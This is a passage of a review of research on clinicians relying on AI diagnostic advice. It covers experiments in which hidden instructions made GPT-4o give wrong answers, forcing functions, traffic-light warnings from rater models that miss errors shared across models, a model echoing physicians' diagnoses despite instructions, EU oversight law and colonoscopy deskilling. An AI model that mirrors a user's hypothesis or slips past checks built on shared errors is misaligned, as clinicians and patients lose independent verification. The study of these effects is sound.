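The third step won't apply everywhere. In the earlier of the two Kenyan studies, the median visit took longer with AI than without it. Even where agreeing saves time, the idea that this makes doctors more likely to agree next time is an assumption. The fourth step takes Croskerry's account of how diagnoses become reflexes and extends it to accepting advice. Testing this step would require following the same doctors for months.

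### Puzzles with right and wrong answers from GPT-4o

The best-known experiments on accepting AI answers without scrutiny didn't involve doctors. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants solved seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. Those with AI could use or ignore a GPT-4o chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The model's age matters little here because the researchers chose its errors.

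In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chat window. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chat window solved 71.0% when the AI's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77.0% with access to AI and 65.3% without it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

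Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, people use the AI but keep reasoning. The theory behind the experiments adds AI as a "System 3" outside the brain, alongside the two familiar kinds of thinking. It also includes an "autopilot" route, in which a person adopts the AI's answer without any thought.

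The 80% figure overstates how many people the AI misled, because many would have given a wrong answer anyway. Suppose that people solved 45.8% of the puzzles when they didn't open the chat, the same as the group without AI. If x is the share they solved after consulting a wrong answer, then

0.472 × 45.8% + 0.528 × x = 31.5%

which gives x of about 19%. Wrong advice would then have cost about 27 right answers in every 100 consultations. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than 80. The estimate is rough, since people who opened the chat may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

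Access to the AI also improved accuracy on average, even though the AI was wrong half the time. People with the AI averaged about 51% (71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong), compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If the two effects stayed the same size, people would gain from any assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time. The study's design accounts for part of the gain, because a wrong answer from the AI does little harm to someone who would have given that answer anyway.

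The answers also don't show how hard anyone thought. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave classed 73.2% of the responses as surrender because the person followed it. They classed 19.7% as offloading because the person rejected it and got the puzzle right, and 7.1% as failed overrides. But someone who worked on the bat-and-ball problem for two minutes, reached 10 cents and then saw the AI give the same answer would count as having surrendered, while someone who glanced at the chat and ignored it could count as having offloaded.

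### Deadlines, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, they were right 32.6% of the time, compared with 46.9% for those with no time limit. Among people who used the chat at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the AI was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. When the AI was right, people with 30 seconds therefore did far better than people with unlimited time but no AI.

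People followed wrong advice no more often with the deadline (72.3% of the time) than without it (74.6%). Similarly, the pathologists made no more harmful changes with a ten-second countdown than without one. Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading, but this may reflect how they defined the two, since a person who rejected the wrong answer and then ran out of time didn't count as offloading.

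In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told after every puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were more selective rather than more suspicious. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

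Part of the improvement probably came from working harder, since accuracy on a puzzle without AI also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The distinction matters for medicine because doctors already have strong reasons to get the answer right but rarely find out within seconds whether they did.

### From puzzles to patients

Shaw and Nave's participants weren't clinicians, and their puzzles didn't require medical knowledge. In the CORA study, physicians abandoned a right answer in 35% of the cases where CORA's answer was wrong. The rough calculation above implies a loss of nearly 60% for the puzzle-solvers who consulted a wrong answer (27 of about 46). Expertise might explain the difference, but CORA's users, unlike the puzzle-solvers, also had to answer before they saw its advice.

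People also tend to make one particular mistake on these puzzles, and the AI's wrong answer was always that mistake, so it confirmed many people's first thought. An AI tool could likewise confirm a doctor's first impression when she mistakes a heart attack without chest pain for indigestion. But if the tool suggests something she hadn't thought of, the conflict may prompt her to analyse the case, and the puzzles provide little evidence about what happens then.

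Trusting the assistant may also have been reasonable. Many participants presumably knew that ChatGPT is usually good at such problems, and in the first two experiments nobody told them when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system can be the best policy. But anyone could have checked the answers with a little arithmetic, whereas a doctor often has to examine the patient again or order a test to check an answer.

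Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues question whether surrender is new. They argue that it is ordinary deference and that a confident human adviser would probably produce much the same results, an objection similar to the one Zwaan and colleagues made to Qazi's trial. They may well be right, but they haven't run that experiment either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave didn't test whether human-like features of the AI contributed to surrender.

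### What German trainees report

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German trainees in general practice between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week. They typically said they worked out their own diagnosis first, then used AI to check it or add to it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

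If they do this, they avoid the first step towards automatism, at least in the form where the AI answers first. But other remarks suggest that confirmation is a risk. One trainee said that after thinking about a case, "I really just want it confirmed", and added that having no senior doctor at hand made asking the AI more tempting. Nine mentioned false security, and one of them described feeling it when the AI's suggestion matched their own idea. Three acknowledged that the AI had strongly influenced them, or nearly had, in some cases.

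One participant also worried that a suggestive question might simply return the doctor's own hypothesis. In that case, agreement is worth less than it seems. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis and describes the symptoms without naming it. If the AI would agree with her 85% of the time when she is right and 20% when she is wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence to

(0.70 × 0.85) / (0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 91%

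Now suppose she asks, "Could this be reflux?" and the AI agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 70% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement should raise her confidence only to 76%, even though the two replies might look identical on the screen. These rates are invented.

The interviews can't show how often trainees really think first. People tend to describe their habits favourably, and Kahneman and Klein point out that people usually don't know where their thoughts come from. Dreher and colleagues recruited through training seminars, and 17 of the 48 trainees they contacted took part, so the group may have been unusually interested in AI. Still, the trainees' accounts are a reason not to assume doctors use AI the way the puzzle-solvers did.

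### Signs of automatism

A doctor who can't name a finding that would change her mind has probably accepted a conclusion without thinking about what would count against it. With suspected shingles, she should be able to name a rash that crosses the midline. For the man with chest pain, it might be pain that comes on with exertion and stops with rest. Being unable to name such a finding is more worrying than deciding quickly, because experts recognise things quickly.

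Another sign is that a clinician can't remember what she thought before she opened the AI tool. She may have started typing before she finished taking the history, or copied the patient's complaint into the chat without asking herself what could cause it. She may also reword a question until the AI's answer matches her own, or stop reading once she reaches the diagnosis she expected.

A complete lack of disagreement is suspicious too. In the invented comparison of 100 cases, only one of the doctor and the tool was right in 20 cases, so they would disagree at least 20 times. Easier questions would produce fewer disagreements. But a doctor who has asked a tool hundreds of difficult questions and can't recall ever disagreeing with it probably hasn't been forming her own view.

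None of these signs has been tested in a clinical trial, and noticing them may not be enough. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a debate about whether teaching doctors to watch for their own biases reduces errors. It seems safer for a doctor to rely on things she can check, such as what she wrote down before opening the tool, than on her sense that she is thinking for herself.

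Kahneman and Klein recommend a more active exercise, the premortem, which Klein developed for teams planning a project. The team imagines that the plan has failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. A doctor could do a shorter version alone before accepting an AI's advice, although this use is untested. If the surgeon had imagined the man with the broken hip falling seriously ill a week after starting the heart failure drug, she might well have thought of his kidneys.

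## Arranging the work so that the clinician still reasons

A doctor who intends to form her own view before opening an AI tool may stop doing so when the clinic is busy. Hospitals and tool designers can build safeguards into the work instead of relying on her to keep the habit. They can decide whether she or the tool answers first, require her to commit to an answer, attach warnings to doubtful advice, or have a second program check the first. All of these safeguards take time or attention, and some have failed in trials.

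### Who answers first

Changing the order needs no new technology, because the same tool can show its answer before or after the doctor gives hers. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using GPT-4, now an old model, with long instructions for working alongside a physician.

Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI chat and kept or revised them. In both groups, the system could also list where its answers matched the physician's and where they differed, with a short criticism of each diagnosis.

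| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The trial's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median.

Physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its answer before or after giving their own. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first did better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). They may also have been faster. After excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, Everett and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's answer took 92 seconds longer per case, or about half an hour a day for a doctor with 20 such cases.

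These results don't show that it is safer for the AI to go first. Nobody planted errors in the advice, and the AI alone scored well above the unaided physicians, so whichever order led them to adopt more of its answers would probably have scored higher. The list of agreements and disagreements also appeared automatically only for the physicians who answered first, so the order wasn't the only difference between the groups. The 75% is that group's score before they saw the AI's answer, so part of their seven-point gain may come from taking a second look. After they saw it, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

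Answering first also probably let the physician's answer influence the model's. The researchers had tried to prevent this by telling the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, which was in the same message. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, but only 3% when it hadn't. The sample covered just two of the six cases, but the gap is very large. A physician who found her own diagnoses in the model's list might have taken this as independent confirmation. Designers can avoid this problem by sending the model the case alone and storing its answer before displaying it beside the physician's.

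### Making the doctor commit

Having to answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement so that a person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought forcing functions to AI advice. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

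When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using a forcing design and 49% for people with no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. The study found no significant differences among the three forcing designs.

Over all the questions, though, forcing made no difference (57% compared with 56%). Since the AI was right on three-quarters of them, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. Forcing seems to have made people more reluctant to accept good advice as well as bad.

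Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted these designs a little less and were less keen to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. The evidence was stronger that people who liked and trusted the system least did best when it was wrong. A hospital that chooses a design by asking staff which they prefer may therefore pick the one that protects patients less.

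Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested whether giving people only part of the AI's explanation would make them think, in two studies with 264 and 210 participants. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

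In the most relevant medical test, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to commit to an answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

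Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and committing first didn't help overall. In the last block, those who had committed first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who hadn't. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but with 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance. They had also deliberately mismatched the sound and its picture in that block, which may have confused people.

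The participants who committed first recognised heart sounds about as accurately without help at the end as at the beginning, so they must have abandoned right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants, who had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, took its disagreement as a sign that they themselves were making mistakes.

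This result is hard to reconcile with the dermatology experiment in which physicians deferred less to written explanations after answering first. Differences between the tasks may explain why. A doctor who has named a skin disease can compare the AI's reasons with her own, but Schlicker's participants could compare only the AI's "normal" or "abnormal" with their own answer, for which they had given no reasons. Everett's second-opinion group had to list findings for and against each diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, which gave them something specific to defend or correct.

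If a hospital does require doctors to commit to an answer, it seems wise to ask for one line of reasoning too, such as "reflux, because it follows meals; would reconsider if exertion brings it on". No trial described here has compared commitments with and without reasoning. The requirement also has to be rare enough that doctors don't start filling it in with stock phrases such as "as above". It makes sense for treatment decisions that would be hard to reverse, but not for routine letters.

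### Traffic lights beside the advice

A warning takes less of the doctor's effort than a forced commitment, because it directs her to the answers most likely to be wrong. Ihsan Qazi's group in Lahore, which had run the earlier trial of planted errors, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians, the control group, saw only the advice. The treatment group also saw two cues when they opened it. The first gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, so that the physicians would not expect perfection. The second showed a percentage and a traffic light for that case, based on the average rating from three models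 from different families.

According to a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry (Syfrah, 2026), the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it reached that level but not 100%, and green, still with a caution, only at 100%.

The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points by which errors lowered scores in the earlier trial, although the model and the physicians were different. The 7.6 points are an average over six cases, three with sound advice and three with errors. If the cues made no difference on the sound cases, they raised scores by about 15 points on the flawed ones. If the cues lowered scores on the sound cases by leading some physicians to reject good advice, the gain on the flawed ones was larger than that.

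The trial tested the two cues together, so either might account for the benefit. The accuracy figure could do harm in other settings, as the 96% may have done for Schlicker's participants. A tool's score on exam questions can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a hospital's own patients, and a doctor who sees a high score may doubt herself when she shouldn't.

A greater worry is that the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. The three rater models would probably not make the same mistake that a person planted in GPT-5.1's advice, so they had a good chance of detecting it. They may share GPT-5.1's own mistakes, because developers train their models on much of the same text. The trial therefore shows that physicians respond usefully to a good warning, but not how often the warning would be good for a model's natural errors.

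### When the models share a mistake

Suppose three models are each wrong in 10% of cases, and a green light appears when all three agree. If their errors were independent, all three would be right in 72.9% of cases and all three wrong in 0.1%. Even if they always made the same mistake in that 0.1%, one green light in 730 would be wrong.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from a misconception that all three share. In 5% of cases they all give the same wrong answer. In the remaining 95%, each is wrong independently about 5.3% of the time, so that its total error rate is still 10%. All three are then right in

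0.95 × 0.947³ = 81% of cases

and the share of green lights that are wrong is

5 / (81 + 5) = 5.8%

or about one in 17. The models are exactly as accurate as before, but a green light is now more than 40 times as likely to be wrong. It also appears on half of the errors in the advice.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often unanimous AI answers are wrong. They put medical exam questions to a system that samples eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and looks for evidence when the answers differ. All eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions from the MedQA benchmark, and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

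Eight samples from one model will share more errors than three models from different companies, and leading models are far more accurate than Qwen3-8B. The 13.4% is therefore not an estimate for the Lahore traffic light. But it shows that no refinement of the vote can solve the problem, because a unanimous vote looks the same whether the answers are right or wrong.

Wang and colleagues looked for other signs of error by having the system search for evidence against its unanimous answer and then answer again. Depending on the test, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for right ones. A change of answer is therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers did not change.

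A designer can also have the tool withhold an answer when such signs are bad. In Wang and colleagues' test, a tool with this kind of rule answered about 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. But these figures imply that roughly four in five of the withheld answers would have been right.

Silence may still suit some doctors better than a warning. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that people who consider themselves expert find it tiring to judge one piece of advice after another, so a tool that sometimes gives none should make them readier to accept the rest. The proposed benefit doesn't extend to people who feel less expert, because they want the help. On that theory, the cardiologist would welcome a tool that gives no advice on hard heart failure cases. The surgeon with the broken-hip patient would be left without help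 at 11 at night, and a message telling her to call the pharmacist would be better than silence or a doubtful dose.

### Counting false alarms and misses

Warnings help only if they expose more errors than they cause. In an invented example, an AI tool gives a doctor 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. Without warnings, she catches 15 of the errors. The hospital then adds a red light that comes on for 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

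She checks every answer that gets a red light and catches three-quarters of the errors among them. But she relaxes when there is no light, and catches only a tenth of the unmarked errors. The false alarms also lead her to reject five right answers. The last column assumes that the models behind the light make many of the same mistakes as the tool, so the light comes on for only 40% of the wrong answers.

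| | No warnings | Light marks 80% of errors | Light marks 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 0 | 135 | 115 |
| Red lights on wrong answers | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Errors she catches | 15 | 31 | 18 |
| Errors that slip through | 35 | 19 | 32 |
| Right answers she rejects because of a light | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total wrong decisions | 35 | 24 | 37 |

The better light prevents 11 wrong decisions in 1,000. The worse one marks 20 real errors but still adds two wrong decisions, because the doctor has become less careful about everything it doesn't mark. She can't easily tell which light she has, because in both columns most red lights are false alarms and she seldom learns about the errors the light missed.

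Checking 135 red lights at three minutes each takes nearly seven hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000 answers. That large saving depends on the doctor continuing to check each red light. Only 30% of the better light's warnings are justified, and clinicians sometimes disregard far more reliable warnings, as they did with many of the red alerts in Kenya.

Lowering the warning light's threshold would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms. A hospital can set a different threshold for each kind of answer, accepting many false alarms about doses of dangerous drugs and very few about the wording of letters. Before buying a warning system, the hospital should ask how many of the tool's own errors the system detects, because a figure based on planted errors may be too high.

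### A second model, or a simple rule

Besides rating an answer, a second model can criticise its reasoning, add what is missing or write a competing plan. The NOHARM study found that the second model helps more when a different model wrote the advice.

Some systems go further and assemble a panel. Bokov and colleagues had eight models write second opinions on difficult published cases. Each model played several specialists, who first gave separate opinions and then agreed on a joint report. The joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria applied to both, including factual grounding. But a language model did the scoring, after the researchers had calibrated it against physicians' ratings. Each panel was also a single model playing every role, so its members could correct one another's slips but would tend to have the same gaps in knowledge.

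Bokov and colleagues cite a large comparison in which panels were only moderately more accurate than a single model, though they used more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long. Some of the gain may come from generating more answers. Discussion can also do harm when pressure to agree suppresses a correct minority opinion. If a panel disagrees, the software should show the doctor the dissenting opinion as well as the agreed one, so that she can look for the fact about her patient that would decide between them.

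The most independent check may be a fixed rule in the prescribing software rather than another language model. The rule can compare every order with the patient's latest kidney test and stop the order if the drug is unsafe at that level of kidney function. It would have caught the surgeon's prescription whatever the AI had told her, because it uses the laboratory result and not her question or the AI's answer. Such rules can catch only dangers that somebody foresaw, and hospitals already know that too many alerts lead doctors to click past them. For a short list of serious, well-understood risks, though, they can stop an unsafe order even if the doctor suspects nothing.

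### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats diagnostic AI as high-risk and makes continuing human oversight a condition of its use, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) explains. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The design must also let overseers remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

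*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* adds that the Act makes hospitals as well as developers responsible for appointing qualified people to oversee the AI, whereas the EU's older medical device law has no specific duty of human oversight. Its example is a system that reads prostate scans and clears some without a radiologist. If the image is poor or the result doesn't fit the scan, the user should send the case to a radiologist and record why.

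These duties do not yet apply. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains which software counts as a medical device. Under US law, software that advises health professionals can be exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The exemption doesn't require health professionals to actually carry out the review.

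The trials suggest that neither awareness nor the ability to review is enough. Qazi's first group of physicians had been trained to use language models and evaluate their output, but planted errors still misled them. CORA's users could read the passages behind every answer, yet they abandoned about a third of the correct answers that it contradicted. Schlicker's participants could overrule the AI at any time, but only six of the 48 reported noticing that it was getting worse. The number rose to 18 when they were asked directly about changes in the system.

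A reviewer is still worth having, since Schlicker's participants did better than the AI once its accuracy had dropped. But the law would protect patients more if it also required evidence that the review works. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants missed the first standard while the AI was reliable and the second after its accuracy dropped. A hospital could test its staff against both by including cases with known answers, some paired with wrong AI advice, in a training session with the tool it uses.

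Hospitals and developers can also notice more easily than individual doctors when a tool gets worse. Suppose an update doubles a tool's error rate from 5% to 10%. A doctor who asks it 20 questions a week will receive about two wrong answers instead of one, and may not recognise either. A hospital that checks 500 random answers before the update and 500 after it should find about 25 errors in the first round and 50 in the second. At three minutes an answer, each round takes 25 hours of staff time, which is modest if hundreds of doctors use the tool. The hospital could then withdraw the update before the extra errors reached many patients, without relying on a tired doctor to overrule the AI.

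## Keeping and building skill while working with AI

Almost every safeguard around an AI tool ultimately relies on a clinician to tell a good answer from a bad one, a skill clinicians have learned largely by working without the tool.

### What practice does

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with tiredness, weight loss and a low sodium level. Without AI, she has to recall the possible causes, which makes them easier to recall next time. Psychologists call this retrieval practice. She also has to turn the findings into her own list of diagnoses, and people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. AHRQ calls this the generation effect, and suggests that doctors who leave their notes to an AI scribe may remember less about their patients. Finally, she gets feedback on her own judgement, for example when she suspects a failing adrenal gland and the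 blood test comes back normal.

If an AI tool supplies the list, she may do none of this. The blood test then shows whether the tool was right, but not whether she would have been right on her own.

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, name three ways that handing complex tasks to AI can damage skill. Deskilling is losing a skill, as when a radiologist who has used AI for years can no longer read scans well without it. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill, as when a student who has always had AI list the possible diagnoses can't list them alone. Mis-skilling is learning AI's errors as correct practice. For example, if a trainee reads 50 AI summaries about a heart failure drug and none mentions the kidney tests it requires, the trainee may conclude that the tests aren't needed.

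Researchers have to look for each of these differently. They can detect deskilling by comparing a doctor's unaided work with her earlier unaided work. A student has no earlier skill to compare, so they can detect never-skilling only by comparing her with similar students who trained without AI. To find mis-skilling, an examiner has to know the tool's typical errors and look for them in the trainee's unaided work.

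### Nineteen experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a flexible camera and removes any adenomas she finds. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer.

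Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The program marked suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The centres were in a trial, so the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

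All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

| | Before AI arrived | After, without AI | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (0.53 to 0.89).

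### Deskilling or different patients

Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed besides AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly.

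Budzyń and colleagues reply that the fall remained after they adjusted for differences between the patients. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should if anything have risen. But the later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the rate. The records also gave no reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, and adjustment can't correct for unrecorded differences. The researchers also argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that their skill was already drifting, but it doesn't address whether the patients were different.

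The most puzzling result is in the last column of the table. The Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with AI, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier (a difference that could be due to chance), whereas Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the ADR by 8.1 percentage points. If the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, both later rates would be low, and the doctors might have lost little or no skill. Budzyń and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the doctors' unaided performance had dropped so far that AI only partly made up for it. If so, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with the unaided performance of doctors whose skills it had already weakened. Data from similar centres that had no AI during the same months would have helped to decide between these explanations.

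The decline was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The women did only about a quarter of the procedures but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression can explain why the best performers fell most, but it explains the overall fall only if the first three months were unusually good for everyone.

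Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Somebody with 27 years of experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. A doctor used to seeing a marker around each growth might search less actively when the AI is off. This would be no better for patients, but attention can recover much faster than a forgotten skill.

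### Results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a different measure from the ADR.

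| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The less experienced doctors started the last phase about 17 months after starting the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

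Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the tool.

That explanation doesn't fit the Japanese evidence so well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Aided and unaided procedures ran side by side there for three years, compared with three months in Poland. Among 4,712 colonoscopies on matched patients, unaided detection didn't decline. It improved among doctors who had started with an ADR of 25% or more and stayed about the same among the others. The study included 53 endoscopists, many more than in Poland or Norway (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026).

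*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, welcomes the result but notes that it came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. (The editorial also describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was experienced.) A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors without AI found larger adenomas more often, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. It suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The two sets of rooms may also have received different kinds of patients, since the researchers matched patients instead of assigning them at random.

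Of the three studies, only the Polish one found a decline, and none randomly assigned some doctors to use AI and others to go without. All three concern spotting growths in moving images. A doctor who reads an AI-written answer uses other abilities, such as recalling causes, weighing evidence and judging whether a trial applies to her patient, and these might fade faster, more slowly or not at all. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, searched for direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. Nobody yet knows whether reading AI text for a year weakens a doctor's unaided reasoning.

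### Students who diagnose with AI

People with the least practice may rely on AI most. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers often responded to every AI alert, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using the tool because they found it distracting. The sample is so small that it only suggests a pattern. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes an editorial warning that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it.

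Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started their hospital placements. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Students with the lowest initial scores improved most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to improve.

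Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, reported more influence from the AI than the other students did. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had helped. A student who adopts a wrong diagnosis this way and is never told it was wrong is at risk of mis-skilling. However, the published results can't show whether students learned or forgot anything, because they include no later test without AI.

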